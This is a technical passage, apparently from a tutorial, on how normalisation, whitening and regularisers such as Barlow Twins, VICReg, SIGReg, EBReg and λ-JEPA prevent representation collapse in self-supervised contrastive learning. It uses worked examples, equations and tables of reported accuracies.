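The BN layer in these runs had no learned scale or shift and used $\epsilon=0$. When Hua and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, accuracy dropped to 34.47%, about the same as with no normaliser. With $\epsilon$ this large, the encoder can lower the loss by shrinking its features, as expected from the derivation of BN. They chose this value, 10,000 times the common default of $10^{-5}$, only to demonstrate the effect, so the result doesn't show that ordinary settings cause the problem.

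With a learned scale and shift, accuracy was 10.00%, which is chance. This loss has no negative term, so it falls as the scale shrinks, which can cause complete collapse. In the earlier example with negative pairs, the same parameter grew without limit. It is less clear why this run did so much worse than the one without any normaliser.

### Whitening in groups

Decorrelated BN replaces the division by each feature's standard deviation with a step called ZCA whitening. Let $\hat X$ hold the features of a batch after subtracting their means, with one row per feature, and write their covariance matrix as $Q\Lambda Q^{\top}$, where the columns of $Q$ are the principal directions and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the variances along them. The whitened features are

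$$Y=Q\,\Lambda^{-1/2}\,Q^{\top}\hat X$$

Read from right to left, the formula rotates the data onto its principal directions, divides the coordinate along each direction by its standard deviation, and rotates the data back. The covariance matrix of $Y$ is then the identity.

We can try this on the three-input table from the first section. After BN, its two features have a correlation of 0.87. The variance is 1.87 along the direction in which both features rise together and 0.13 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. Whitening shrinks the first direction by a factor of 1.37 and stretches the second by a factor of 2.7. A moves to (−1.22, 0.71), B to (1.22, 0.71) and C to (0, −1.41). The squared distance between each pair is now 6, so the points form an equilateral triangle.

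They would do so for any other three inputs. Whenever a batch has exactly one more input than there are features, whitening puts all the inputs at the same distance from one another, whatever the encoder computed. Only the orientation of the figure they form depends on the data. With a smaller batch, whitening is impossible. Subtracting the mean leaves $B$ inputs with at most $B-1$ directions of variation, so the covariance matrix of $B$ or more features has a direction with zero variance, and whitening would have to divide by zero. Batches therefore need to be clearly larger than the number of features whitened together.

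Decorrelated BN meets this requirement by splitting the $D$ features into groups of $G$ and whitening each group separately. The batch size then only has to exceed $G$, and a pass takes on the order of $BDG$ operations instead of $BD^2$. The run with 128 outputs put them all in one group. But with 512 outputs in groups of 64, the encoder can repeat the same 64 features in all eight groups and still satisfy the whitening constraint within each group.

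Hua and colleagues address this by shuffling the features before grouping them and restoring the order afterwards. Any two features then share a group about 12% of the time, so an encoder can't reliably keep duplicate features in separate groups. Shuffling raised linear accuracy from 86.32% to 89.50% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.49% to 62.95% on CIFAR-100. Their reproduction of SimCLR reached 86.96% and 55.86% on the same datasets. On ImageNet, the shuffled version reached 65.18% after 200 epochs, below the 67.5% they list for MoCo v2, a contrastive method.

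Their usual group size was half the batch size. On CIFAR-10, increasing the group size from 16 to 64 raised linear accuracy from 85.52% to 88.75%, but groups of 128 gave 88.29%. Decorrelation also failed when they replaced squared distance with cosine similarity. They attribute this to dividing by the embedding's length, which makes each feature's gradient depend on all the other features.

### Barlow Twins and VICReg

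Some methods add a penalty on correlation to the loss instead of whitening the features. Barlow Twins, from 2021, standardises each feature over the batch, as BN does, and computes the correlation $T_{pq}$ between feature $p$ of the first copies and feature $q$ of the second copies. Its loss is

$$L=\sum_p(1-T_{pp})^2+\lambda\sum_{p\neq q}T_{pq}^2$$

The first sum is smallest when each feature agrees across copies, and the second is smallest when different features are uncorrelated, so the target for $T$ is the identity matrix. In the two-feature example, the correlations between copies are 0.95 for $x_1$ and 0.55 for $x_2$. Using $x_1$ twice gives a loss of $0.005+1.805\lambda$, while using both features gives 0.205. The redundant solution therefore has the higher loss when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.11.

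The second sum never compares two features of the same copy. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) explains that features within one copy may therefore stay correlated until the target is met exactly. At that point the two sets of standardised embeddings coincide, and both are white.

Beitollahi and colleagues apply a looser constraint to the same correlation matrix. Their feature-wise loss is InfoNCE with the roles of inputs and features swapped, so each feature must be matched to its partner among all $D$ features of the other copies. The loss only requires $T_{pp}$ to be larger than the other correlations in its row, and sets no target value for any of them. They standardise the features first and find that adding this loss to ordinary InfoNCE works better than either loss alone.

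VICReg, which Bardes, Ponce and LeCun published in 2022, doesn't standardise at all. It adds two penalties to the mean squared distance between positive pairs:

$$v=\frac1D\sum_{k}\max\!\Big(0,\;\gamma-\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_k+\epsilon}\Big),\qquad c=\operatorname*{mean}_{j\neq k}\;C_{jk}^2$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}_k$ is the variance of feature $k$ over the batch, the target $\gamma$ is usually 1, and $C_{jk}$ is the covariance of features $j$ and $k$ within one set of copies. The first penalty is a hinge that pushes a feature's standard deviation up to the target and has no effect above it. The covariance penalty discourages duplicated features.

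These losses respond quite differently to a change in size:

| Part of the loss | If all features shrink | If all features grow |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins, or any loss after BN or whitening | no change | no change |
| VICReg's variance hinge | rises below the target | no change above the target |
| VICReg's attraction term | falls | rises if copies differ |
| VICReg's covariance penalty | falls | rises if features are correlated |

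The variance hinge only prevents the features from shrinking. This is enough in VICReg, because no term there favours growth past the hinge's target, and the other two terms usually oppose it. Doubling the features multiplies the attraction term by 4 and the covariance penalty by 16. But the hinge would not bound an unbounded contrastive loss. If it were added to the plain subtraction of distances, it would drop to zero once the features' standard deviation reached the target, and the loss would keep falling as the features grew.

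How well the hinge prevents shrinking depends on whether it acts on the standard deviation or the variance, and its designers called the choice of standard deviation crucial. *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin* (Dizayee, 2026) compares the two by training a ResNet-18 with each. When a feature's standard deviation has shrunk to 0.1, a hinge on the variance pushes it outwards with a slope of only 0.2, which keeps falling as the feature shrinks. A hinge on the standard deviation still pushes with a slope of about 1. It weakens only when the standard deviation falls below $\sqrt\epsilon$, here 0.01, where it acts like a variance hinge with 50 times the strength.

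At the default weight of 1, the variance hinge and the standard-deviation hinge reached about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, 89.53% and 89.58%. The variance hinge needed a much larger weight to prevent collapse. Training collapsed at a weight of 0.35 but not at 0.4 with the variance hinge, and at 0.003 but not at 0.01 with the standard-deviation hinge. Just above each threshold, the runs looked collapsed for 35 to 50 epochs before they started to learn, so an early accuracy check could wrongly suggest collapse.

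Dizayee also found that only 15% of the features were still below the target at the end of one run with the variance hinge at its default weight, so the hinge had stopped acting on most of them. At a weight of 100, the loss became NaN with both hinges. The endless growth that unbounded losses cause is an unlikely explanation, because a hinge gives no reward above its target.

### A solution that passes whitening

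Suppose we have 100 images and give 98 of them the value 0 for some feature, one the value $\sqrt{50}$ and one the value $-\sqrt{50}$. The mean is 0 and the variance is $(50+50)/100=1$. For a second feature we do the same with two different images:

| Images | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.07 | 0 |
| 2 | −7.07 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 7.07 |
| 4 | 0 | −7.07 |
| 5 to 100 | 0 | 0 |

No image has a nonzero value for both features, so their correlation is zero. If both copies of each image receive the same embedding, the attraction term is also zero. BN and whitening would leave these features unchanged, and their loss under Barlow Twins and VICReg would be zero. Yet 96 of the 100 images have the same embedding, and the other four could be any four images.

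Karakasis and Saad make the general point in their tutorial and credit the argument to Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Generalized Canonical Correlation Analysis*. For $D$ features, their version needs only $D+1$ images with nonzero embeddings. It concerns canonical correlation analysis, a classical method that transforms two views of the same thing, such as a sound recording and the tongue movements that produced it, to make the outputs as correlated as possible. Whitening is the method's standard constraint. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) proves that such a method can recover the hidden factors behind the data, and the proof requires a constraint equivalent to whitening. But the mostly-zero solution shows that whitening isn't sufficient when the data are finite and the encoder is flexible enough.

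A negative term with unequal weights takes different values in the two cases. For the table above, the average of $\exp(-0.1\,d^2)$ over negative pairs is 0.92, because most pairs are at distance zero. For two independent Gaussian features, it is 0.71. The plain sum of squared distances is identical in the two cases.

The argument shows only that such solutions exist for an encoder that can assign any value to any training image, not that real encoders end up in them. A real encoder would have to pick out the same few images through every crop and colour change. Random batches also discourage these solutions, but at most mildly. If a feature is nonzero for 2% of the images, a batch of 256 contains about five nonzero values on average, but some batches contain only one or two. VICReg's hinge penalises those batches and doesn't reward batches with nine. By a rough calculation, the average penalty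 is about 0.1 for such a feature and about 0.02 for a Gaussian feature.

Sparse features can be very useful. For example, a feature that responds only to lorries would be zero for most images. The solution in the table is worthless because the images its features respond to are arbitrary.

The accuracies above suggest that trained networks usually avoid this degenerate solution, since features that ignored image content would not give 84% to 90% on CIFAR-10. This evidence is indirect, though, because linear evaluation uses the features before the projection head and the constraint applies after it. Karakasis and Saad describe a related failure in deep canonical correlation analysis, where He and colleagues saw performance drop sharply as training continued and linked the drop to weight matrices losing rank. This failure looks more like dimensional collapse than isolated spikes.

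### Matching the whole distribution

A stricter regulariser can constrain the entire distribution of the embeddings, not just their mean and covariance. LeJEPA (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian with variance one in every direction. Its regulariser, SIGReg, projects the embeddings onto many random directions and checks each projection with the Epps–Pulley test. This test averages functions such as $\cos(tx)$ over the projected values $x$ and compares the results with the averages that a Gaussian would give. At $t=1$ the Gaussian average is 0.61. For the mostly-zero embeddings in the table, the average is at least 0.92 in every direction, since 96 of the 100 values are zero, where the cosine is 1, and the other four cosines are at least $-1$. SIGReg therefore penalises this solution, which whitening accepts.

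Matching the embeddings to a Gaussian doesn't exclude every meaningless solution. A sufficiently flexible encoder could assign each training image a random draw from the Gaussian, the same for both copies. The embeddings would match the target distribution and agree perfectly across copies, but contain no information about which images resemble each other. Any method that only requires agreement on a finite training set has this problem if the encoder is flexible enough.

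Like the variance hinge, SIGReg is weak once a model has collapsed. *VISReg* (2026) reports that it fails to provide a strong gradient there, whereas Barlow Twins does provide one. At least for embeddings at the origin, this is because the cosine in SIGReg's loss is flat at zero, so moving a collapsed embedding slightly barely changes the loss. *VISReg* therefore controls size with a separate variance term. It controls the shape of the distribution by sorting the values along each projection and comparing them with sorted values from a Gaussian, which gives the 2-Wasserstein distance. A stop-gradient keeps the shape term from interfering with the size.

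EBReg, from *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (Kappiyath, Sreelatha and colleagues, 2026), reaches the same Gaussian by maximising the entropy of the embeddings, a measure of how spread out their distribution is. Entropy has the same flaw as an unbounded negative term, because multiplying $D$ features by $c$ raises it by $D\log c$ without changing anything useful. EBReg therefore needs the size of the embeddings to be fixed first, typically by BN without a learned scale or shift. When the mean is zero and the total variance is fixed, the distribution with the highest entropy is a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction.

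Computing the entropy would require the density of the embeddings, which is unknown. EBReg instead adds noise to the embeddings and trains a small network to predict the noise, as diffusion models do for images. The prediction gives the score, a vector pointing towards regions where embeddings are denser. The encoder moves its embeddings in the opposite direction, while the attraction term holds positive pairs together. The small network gets 16 updates for every encoder update so that it can keep up with the changing embeddings. Training a large vision transformer (ViT), a type of image network, took 13.6% longer with EBReg than with SIGReg.

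The theory behind EBReg only partly covers collapse. If the embeddings have no variance in some direction, the average push in that direction is zero, so exact collapse is a stationary point. If they have a little variance there, the push increases it. Both results assume a perfect score network, and the result for small variance also assumes that the embeddings are Gaussian in that direction and independent of the rest. Neither result gives a guarantee for training as a whole.

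The noise also limits what EBReg can detect. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of a standardised feature, is a good measure of spikes. It is 3 for a Gaussian and 50 for each feature in the table above. The default noise in the ResNet-50 runs has a standard deviation of 4.5. Adding it to features of variance one would reduce their kurtosis from 50 to 3.1. The mostly-zero solution would still have lower entropy than a Gaussian, but the difference would be minute. Less noise might not help, because accuracy fell from 67.92% to 62.32% when the standard deviation was reduced from 4.5 to 4.25.

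### Collapse before the projection head

λ-JEPA goes back to the mean and covariance. Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *λ-JEPA*, use the penalty

$$\tfrac12\Big[\|\mu\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma-\log\det(\Sigma+\epsilon I)-D\Big]$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the embeddings after averaging over the altered copies of each image. The averaging ensures that differences between copies hardly count as spread. If $\epsilon=0$, the penalty is zero for any embeddings with mean zero and identity covariance, so the mostly-zero solution passes.

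Unlike VICReg's hinge, this penalty increases when the variance is too large as well as when it is too small. For a single feature with mean zero and variance $P$ it equals $\tfrac12(P-\log P-1)$, which is 1.8 at $P=0.01$ and 47 at $P=100$. The logarithm penalises shrinking, as in the loss of Torralba and Weiss, and the trace penalises growth. The penalty would bound the plain subtraction of distances only if its weight were large enough. In the two-feature example, that loss falls by 1.9 for each unit of variance in $x_1$, and the penalty rises by about half its weight, so the weight would have to exceed 3.8.

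λ-JEPA differs in applying the penalty to both the projection head's output and the features that enter the head, because whitening the output alone guarantees little about those features, which are the ones people use after training. Demirel and colleagues give a small example in which the encoder's features are $(X,0)$, where $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the projection head outputs $(X,|X|)$. The two outputs are uncorrelated and both vary, so they would be white after rescaling, but only one of the encoder's features varies. The researchers also found that in trained networks, particularly with LeJEPA and VISReg, the features before the projection head varied in fewer directions than its output.

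Two sets of ImageNet runs, each 100 epochs long, allow a comparison between regularisers that constrain only the mean and covariance and those that aim for a whole distribution. The first is from Kappiyath and colleagues and the second from Demirel and colleagues:

| Network | Regulariser | What it constrains | Linear accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | VICReg | variance and covariance | 68.02 |
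| ResNet-50 | SIGReg (LeJEPA) | whole distribution | 66.42 |
| ResNet-50 | EBReg | whole distribution | 67.92 |
| ViT-B | LeJEPA | whole distribution | 69.7 |
| ViT-B | VISReg | whole distribution | 70.3 |
| ViT-B | λ-JEPA | mean and covariance, also before the projection head | 74.2 |

Constraining the whole distribution does not give the best result in either set. If training often produced solutions like the mostly-zero one, we would expect VICReg and λ-JEPA to suffer most, but they perform best. However, the margins within the ResNet-50 runs are small and can change with the network. EBReg led SIGReg by 1.5 points with ResNet-50 but by only 0.25 on a larger transformer (75.57% against 75.32%). λ-JEPA's lead of about four points could also come from the extra penalty before the projection head rather than from the choice of statistics.

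To isolate the effect of that extra penalty, Demirel and colleagues also trained six existing methods, including SimCLR, BYOL and VICReg, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with and without the penalty on the encoder's features, changing nothing else. The penalty made the features vary in more directions and improved nearest-neighbour and linear accuracy for all six methods, though VICReg's linear accuracy rose only a little. The similarity of positive pairs generally fell, so the gains didn't come from making altered copies of an image agree more closely.

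## Scaling each embedding to unit length

Most contrastive methods divide each embedding by its own norm, without using batch statistics. Lee and colleagues note that this step simplifies the theory and consistently improves performance in experiments. Normalising also puts a lower bound on losses that could otherwise decrease forever as the features grow. Two points on the unit sphere have a squared distance of at most 4, so the plain difference of squared distances can't fall below −4, and its inner-product version can't fall below −2.

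### The lowest loss on the sphere

For InfoNCE, the bound depends on the batch size and the temperature. Suppose each embedding has $B$ candidates, one partner and $B-1$ negatives. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the partner's lead $m_j$ over a negative is at most 2, and

$$\ell=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j}e^{-m_j/\tau}\Big)\;\ge\;\log\!\big(1+(B-1)\,e^{-2/\tau}\big)$$

With more than two candidates, no encoder reaches this bound, because the embeddings can't all point in opposite directions. If positive pairs coincide, the batch contains $B$ unit vectors with some average cosine $c$ between them. The squared length of their sum is $B+B(B-1)c$, which can't be negative, so $c$ is at least $-1/(B-1)$. At the minimum described earlier, where different images are all equally far apart, every negative pair has exactly this cosine. For 256 candidates and at least 255 dimensions, where uniform guessing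 gives a loss of 5.55, the values are:

| Temperature | Simple bound | Lowest loss on the sphere | Partner's share at that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.57 | 4.55 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.74 | 3.56 | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 0.011 | 98.9% |

The last row has the batch size and temperature that Yeh and colleagues used for their decoupled loss. Unit-length embeddings can reach the minimum of the loss, whereas InfoNCE on unnormalised features approaches zero only as the features grow without bound.

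Cosines make a bigger difference to the loss that *MCDA* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses to diagnose depression and autism from brain scans. Two of the loss's three terms are InfoNCE with the sign reversed, which keeps different views of the same scan apart. InfoNCE with raw inner products has no upper bound, so the reversed terms would have no lower bound. With cosines, each stays above $-\log(1+(B-1)e^{2/\tau})$. At the paper's batch size of 45, temperature of 0.5 and chosen weights, the whole contrastive loss can't go below about −13.2. Zhang, Liu and colleagues add that such a bound doesn't guarantee stable training or convergence.

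### Why a temperature becomes necessary

Fixing the length also limits how sharp the softmax can be at a given temperature. The table shows that at a temperature of 1, even a perfect encoder gives the right partner a probability of only 1.1%. With raw inner products, the network could sharpen the softmax by lengthening its embeddings. With unit-length embeddings it can't, so the designer has to set the sharpness by choosing $\tau$. Dividing cosines by $\tau$ is the same as taking inner products between embeddings of length $1/\sqrt\tau$, which is about 3.2 for a temperature of 0.1.

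The choice also determines which examples drive training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Heated-Up Softmax Embedding*, analysed this for classifiers, and the same calculation works for InfoNCE. The gradient that raises the partner's score has size $(1-q)/\tau$, where $q$ is the partner's share of the softmax. In the small example with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2, the question is easy if the partner has the 0.9 and hard if a negative has it and the partner has the 0.1:

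| Temperature | Gradient, easy question | Gradient, hard question | Hard ÷ easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.067 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.69 | 3.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.000002 | 20 | 9 million |

At a high temperature, training treats all questions nearly alike, so it spends much of its effort on pairs that the encoder already gets right. At a very low temperature, it ignores every question that the encoder answers correctly, even by a narrow margin. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits and found that too low a temperature left many examples near the boundary between classes, while too high a temperature made it hard for training to converge. To address this, they trained at a medium temperature first and then fine-tuned at a higher one.

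Long embeddings have the same effect as a low temperature, which was one early reason for fixing their length. *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (2017) explains that a network trained with an ordinary softmax can lower its loss by lengthening the features of easy faces while neglecting difficult ones.

A learned temperature brings back part of the old problem, because lowering $\tau$ sharpens the softmax just as longer embeddings would. InfoNCE still can't fall below zero, but the lower bound on the decoupled loss contains $-2/\tau$, which goes to minus infinity as $\tau$ goes to zero. The decoupled loss therefore needs a fixed $\tau$ or a lower limit on $\tau$.

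### No comparison across the batch

Unit-length normalisation scales each embedding separately, so unlike batch normalisation it works with a batch of one and behaves the same during and after training. It also prevents a single unusual input from accounting for a large share of the batch's total squared norm.

Scaling to unit length treats each embedding separately, so it allows every input to have the same embedding. In a batch of $B$ unit vectors, the squared distances over all ordered pairs add up to zero if the vectors are identical and to $2B^2$ if the vectors sum to zero. Because this total can vary, a negative term that averages all squared distances still has a gradient on the unit sphere, although it has no effect after batch normalisation. The term pushes the average embedding towards zero.

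Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared batch normalisation with unit-length normalisation in their classifiers. They used batch normalisation without a learned scale and divided its output by $\sqrt D$, so that the typical embedding had a length close to one. Batch normalisation worked slightly better, perhaps because subtracting the mean spreads out embeddings of categories that look alike. In BYOL's loss, however, unit-length normalisation worked better.

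### Growth before the normalisation

The network still outputs an embedding of some other length before the division. Let $h$ be this raw embedding, $z=h/\|h\|$ the unit vector that enters the loss, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$. The gradient that reaches the network is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\frac{1}{\|h\|}\,\big(I-zz^{\top}\big)\,g$$

The matrix removes the part of $g$ along $z$, so the gradient is orthogonal to the raw embedding. For a loss that only raises the cosine with a partner at angle $\varphi$, Draganov and colleagues give the gradient's size as $\sin\varphi/\|h\|$. They show that InfoNCE gradients are also orthogonal to the embedding and inversely proportional to its norm.

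A step at right angles to a vector makes it longer, by Pythagoras' theorem. With learning rate $\gamma$, the new squared norm is

$$\|h'\|^2=\|h\|^2+\gamma^2\,\frac{\sin^2\varphi}{\|h\|^2}$$

Input A in the three-input table has the raw embedding (3, 4), with norm 5. Suppose its partner points along (1, 0), so the cosine between them is 0.6. A step with a learning rate of 1 moves A by (0.128, −0.096), which turns it by 1.8 degrees and lengthens it to 5.003. Input B is (6, 8), which has the same direction and twice the norm, so its loss is the same. But its gradient is half as large, and each unit of movement turns it half as far, so it turns by only 0.46 degrees, a quarter as much as A.

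Draganov and colleagues prove more generally that if both embeddings in a positive pair have norm $\rho$, one training step raises their cosine similarity by less than $2\gamma\sin^2\varphi/\rho^2$. Fast progress therefore requires short raw embeddings, but training lengthens them.

This growth is a side effect of taking steps of finite size, like the slow lengthening of weights under BN in the two-feature example. It differs from divergence because lengthening the raw embedding doesn't lower the loss. The growth also slows over time. If the partner were at the same angle at every step, $\|h\|^4$ would rise by about $2\gamma^2\sin^2\varphi$ per step, so the norm would grow only as the fourth root of the number of steps. Input A would take about 7,300 steps to double in length and another 117,000 to double again. The angle turned per step would shrink in proportion to one over the square root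 of the number of steps, much as it would if the learning rate were gradually lowered.

Draganov and colleagues credit several parts of this argument to earlier work. Wang and colleagues identified the growth in embedding length in 2017, while working on face verification, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues noted in 2018 that longer embeddings receive smaller gradients. *Deep Metric Learning with Spherical Embedding* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2020) proved that the effective learning rate for the direction is $\gamma/\|h\|^2$ under ordinary gradient descent. Under Adam, an optimiser that adjusts for the size of past gradients, it is roughly $\gamma/\|h\|$, so the slowdown is milder.

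Training also slows as positive pairs become aligned, regardless of the embeddings' norms. *Diversity Is All You Need for Contrastive Learning* (2025) recorded SimCLR's gradients over the first 200 training steps. Their size was roughly proportional to one minus the cosine of the positive pair, and they were nearly zero once that cosine passed 0.8. Slow training may therefore be due to long embeddings, well-aligned positive pairs or both.

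### Keeping the raw norms small

Draganov and colleagues tried three remedies on SimCLR and SimSiam, judging them by nearest-neighbour accuracy. The simplest was weight decay, which nearly all such methods already use. Suitable values gradually reduced the norms and improved accuracy, especially for SimSiam, but a value of 0.05 made training collapse. SimSiam's norms could also shrink without weight decay, although in theory each step should lengthen every embedding. The theory treats embeddings as free to move separately, whereas a real network produces them all from shared weights.

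Weight decay takes time to act, so the second remedy, cut-initialisation, divides all the network's weights by a constant before training starts. After 100 epochs at the default weight decay, dividing by 2 raised SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 40.5% to 42.8%, but dividing by 8 lowered it to 36.8%. Dividing by 8 raised SimSiam's accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, from 40.5% to 50.2%.

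A single training step can turn very short embeddings too far, which may be why the larger divisor hurt SimCLR. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* links overly large steps to dimensional collapse and derives a safe upper limit on the learning rate that depends on the smallest embedding norm before normalisation.

The third remedy, GradScale, multiplies each embedding's gradient by the embedding's norm and does not rescale the embedding itself. This cancels the $1/\|h\|$ in the gradient, but a longer embedding still rotates less for a step of the same size, so one of the two factors in the slowdown remains. Draganov and colleagues also prove that the rescaled gradient is not the gradient of any loss, so GradScale changes the optimisation and has no equivalent objective.

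After 500 epochs, the accuracies (in %) were:

| Method | Dataset | Default | Cut-initialisation | GradScale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | CIFAR-10 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| SimCLR | CIFAR-100 | 51.9 | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| SimCLR | ImageNet-100 | 59.4 | 60.9 | did not converge |
| SimSiam | CIFAR-10 | 87.0 | 89.0 | – |
| SimSiam | CIFAR-100 | 61.1 | 61.5 | – |
| SimSiam | ImageNet-100 | 62.0 | 67.2 | – |
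| SimCLR | CIFAR-10, imbalanced | 56.5 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| SimCLR | CIFAR-100, imbalanced | 24.3 | 26.3 | 29.1 |
| SimCLR | Flowers, imbalanced | 42.6 | 61.6 | 47.2 |
| SimSiam | CIFAR-10, imbalanced | 47.0 | 61.7 | – |
| SimSiam | CIFAR-100, imbalanced | 21.6 | 31.5 | – |
| SimSiam | Flowers, imbalanced | 22.5 | 39.9 | – |

In the imbalanced datasets, some classes have far more images than others. GradScale has no scores for SimSiam because it failed to converge on methods without negative pairs. It also failed to converge for SimCLR on ImageNet-100. GradScale needed a new learning-rate schedule, and the researchers kept the first fairly stable one they found, so better tuning might make some of these runs converge.

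Most gains on the balanced datasets are small, and part of the benefit is faster training. In a separate SimSiam comparison at a batch size of 1,024, accuracy after 100 epochs was 44.3% with cut-initialisation and 32.6% without it, but after 500 epochs the figures were 61.5% and 61.3%. The gains on imbalanced data are much larger, but cut-initialisation changes every layer, so shorter embeddings may not explain all of its effect. GradScale is a cleaner test of the theory, and it raised SimCLR's accuracy by about five points on each imbalanced dataset.

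Zhang, Yu and colleagues tried removing the norm from the gradient in 2018, without significant improvement. The raw norms in their networks were very similar, so the correction did little more than change the overall learning rate. Zhang, Li and Zhang saw widely varying norms in networks trained on photographs of birds and cars, and proposed a penalty that pulls each norm towards the batch average. This evens out progress between inputs but doesn't stop the average norm from rising.

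### Norms as a measure of confidence

If every update lengthens an embedding, inputs that resemble much of the training data should end up with the longest embeddings. Draganov and colleagues tested this in a simulation with four classes, the first making up about half the data, the second about a quarter, and so on. The more frequent classes had higher average norms.

Trained image networks showed the same pattern. SimCLR and SimSiam networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave slightly shorter embeddings to new CIFAR-10 images than to their training images, and much shorter ones to CIFAR-100 images. Nearest-neighbour accuracy rose steadily with embedding length. About 50 people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image, and they tended to agree more closely on images with longer embeddings.

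Unit-length normalisation discards the information in an embedding's norm before the loss or a cosine search can use it. Anyone running the network can still read the norm before the division, for example to flag unfamiliar inputs. However, the link between the norm and errors is an empirical observation, and Draganov and colleagues leave open how tightly the norm constrains the chance of an error.

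A search system can also normalise only one side of each pair. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* describes a score that divides the query embedding by its norm but leaves the document embedding $d$ unnormalised, giving $\|d\|\cos\theta$. The norm of a document's embedding can then affect its rank. But training can again sharpen the softmax by increasing these norms, so a loss such as the decoupled one would have no lower bound.

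### Protection against shrinking

Unit-length normalisation allows a constant embedding, but it may make collapse to zero less likely in methods that train only on positive pairs. In the linear model of BYOL that Tian, Chen and Ganguli analysed, weight decay above $1/(4(1+\sigma^2))$ (0.125 in the earlier example, where $\sigma^2=1$) shrinks every direction of the embedding to zero. Their model uses a plain squared distance, whereas BYOL and SimSiam normalise their embeddings before comparing them.

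Bao (2025), in *Feature Normalization Prevents Collapse of Non-contrastive Learning Dynamics*, repeats the analysis with cosines. The equation for the predictor strength $p$ along one direction becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p\left[\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\left(\frac{p}{N_\Phi N_\Psi}-\frac{N_\times\,p^2}{N_\Psi^2}-\frac{2p^5}{N_\Phi N_\Psi^3}\right)-\eta\right]$$

where $N_\Phi$ is the norm of the encoder's weight matrix, $N_\Psi$ is the norm of the encoder and predictor matrices multiplied together, $N_\times$ measures how well predictions line up with embeddings, and $\eta$ is the weight decay. The direction grows only if the first part of the bracket exceeds $\eta$. With $\sigma^2=0.1$, $N_\times=1$ and both norms equal to 1, that part is at most 0.20, so a weight decay of 0.5 shrinks the direction. But shrinking also reduces the norms in the denominators. Once both have fallen to 0.5, the first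 part can reach 0.69, and a stable nonzero value of $p$ exists again.

By the gradient formula, shorter raw embeddings receive larger gradients, so the loss counteracts weight decay more strongly as the network's weights shrink. In a simulation with 50 times SimSiam's default weight decay, zero was the only stable value for the leading direction for about 2,200 epochs, and then a nonzero one appeared. Bao also trained SimSiam with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under much heavier weight decay than the default, and accuracy stayed above chance.

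Bao's theory assumes a linear encoder, Gaussian data, very many dimensions and infinitely small training steps. It also keeps SimSiam's predictor and stop-gradient. Without the stop-gradient, Chen and He's networks gave every input the same embedding, even though the embeddings were normalised. Bao shows that weight decay need not shrink the embeddings to zero, but they could still all point in the same direction.

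Experiments with real networks don't fully agree with the theory. In Bao's model, no amount of weight decay forces a collapse, yet Draganov and colleagues saw one with a weight decay of 0.05. The difference may arise because training takes finite steps, which turn very short embeddings too far. Bao also reports that BYOL and SimSiam collapse immediately without normalisation in the loss, but Grill and colleagues trained BYOL without it and saw no collapse. Normalisation therefore seems helpful against shrinking but not strictly necessary.

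### A signature verifier that trained better without it

Ramos Parracho (2025), in the undergraduate project *Signature Forgery Detection* at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, reports that unit-length normalisation made training less stable. He trained a small network to tell genuine signatures from forgeries, using outlines of the ink and estimates of pen pressure as input. He used the loss that Hadsell and her co-workers introduced, with a margin of 1, and normalised the embeddings because he expected unconstrained ones to be unstable. The gradients and the loss oscillated strongly with normalisation and became steadier when he removed it.

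He suggests that small errors in the gradient caused large changes of angle on the sphere, and that the length of an embedding helps separate genuine signatures from forged ones. The first explanation fits the gradient formula if the raw embeddings were short, since the same learning rate then turns them much further. A lower learning rate might have stopped the oscillation, but he reports neither the raw norms nor a test with a lower rate. The second explanation also lacks a direct test, because he doesn't compare the accuracy of the two versions.

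The result comes from training curves for one small network with a margin loss, which never needed normalisation to prevent endless growth. Removing normalisation from the decoupled loss would remove its lower bound. For margin losses, the result is a good reason to try training without normalisation, or with a lower learning rate, when the curves oscillate.

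## Penalties and bounded losses as alternatives

An alternative to normalising the features is to change the loss so that enlarging them eventually stops lowering it. The features can then take any size, and the loss determines the best one. Some losses limit how strongly they push negative pairs apart, and others add a penalty.

### A push that stops at a set distance

The margin loss of Hadsell and colleagues can't fall below zero because its attraction and repulsion terms are both non-negative. Once every negative pair is at least the margin $m$ apart, scaling up the features doesn't reduce the loss, and it raises the loss if the features in any positive pair still differ.

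In the two-feature example, suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the encoder outputs a single feature. With equal weight on the two averages, the loss is lowest at a standard deviation of $0.95m$ if the encoder outputs the stable feature, and $0.41m$ if it outputs the unstable one. Both values are proportional to $m$, so the margin only sets the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying $m$ and all the embeddings by ten multiplies the loss by 100 but doesn't change how the embeddings are arranged relative to each other.

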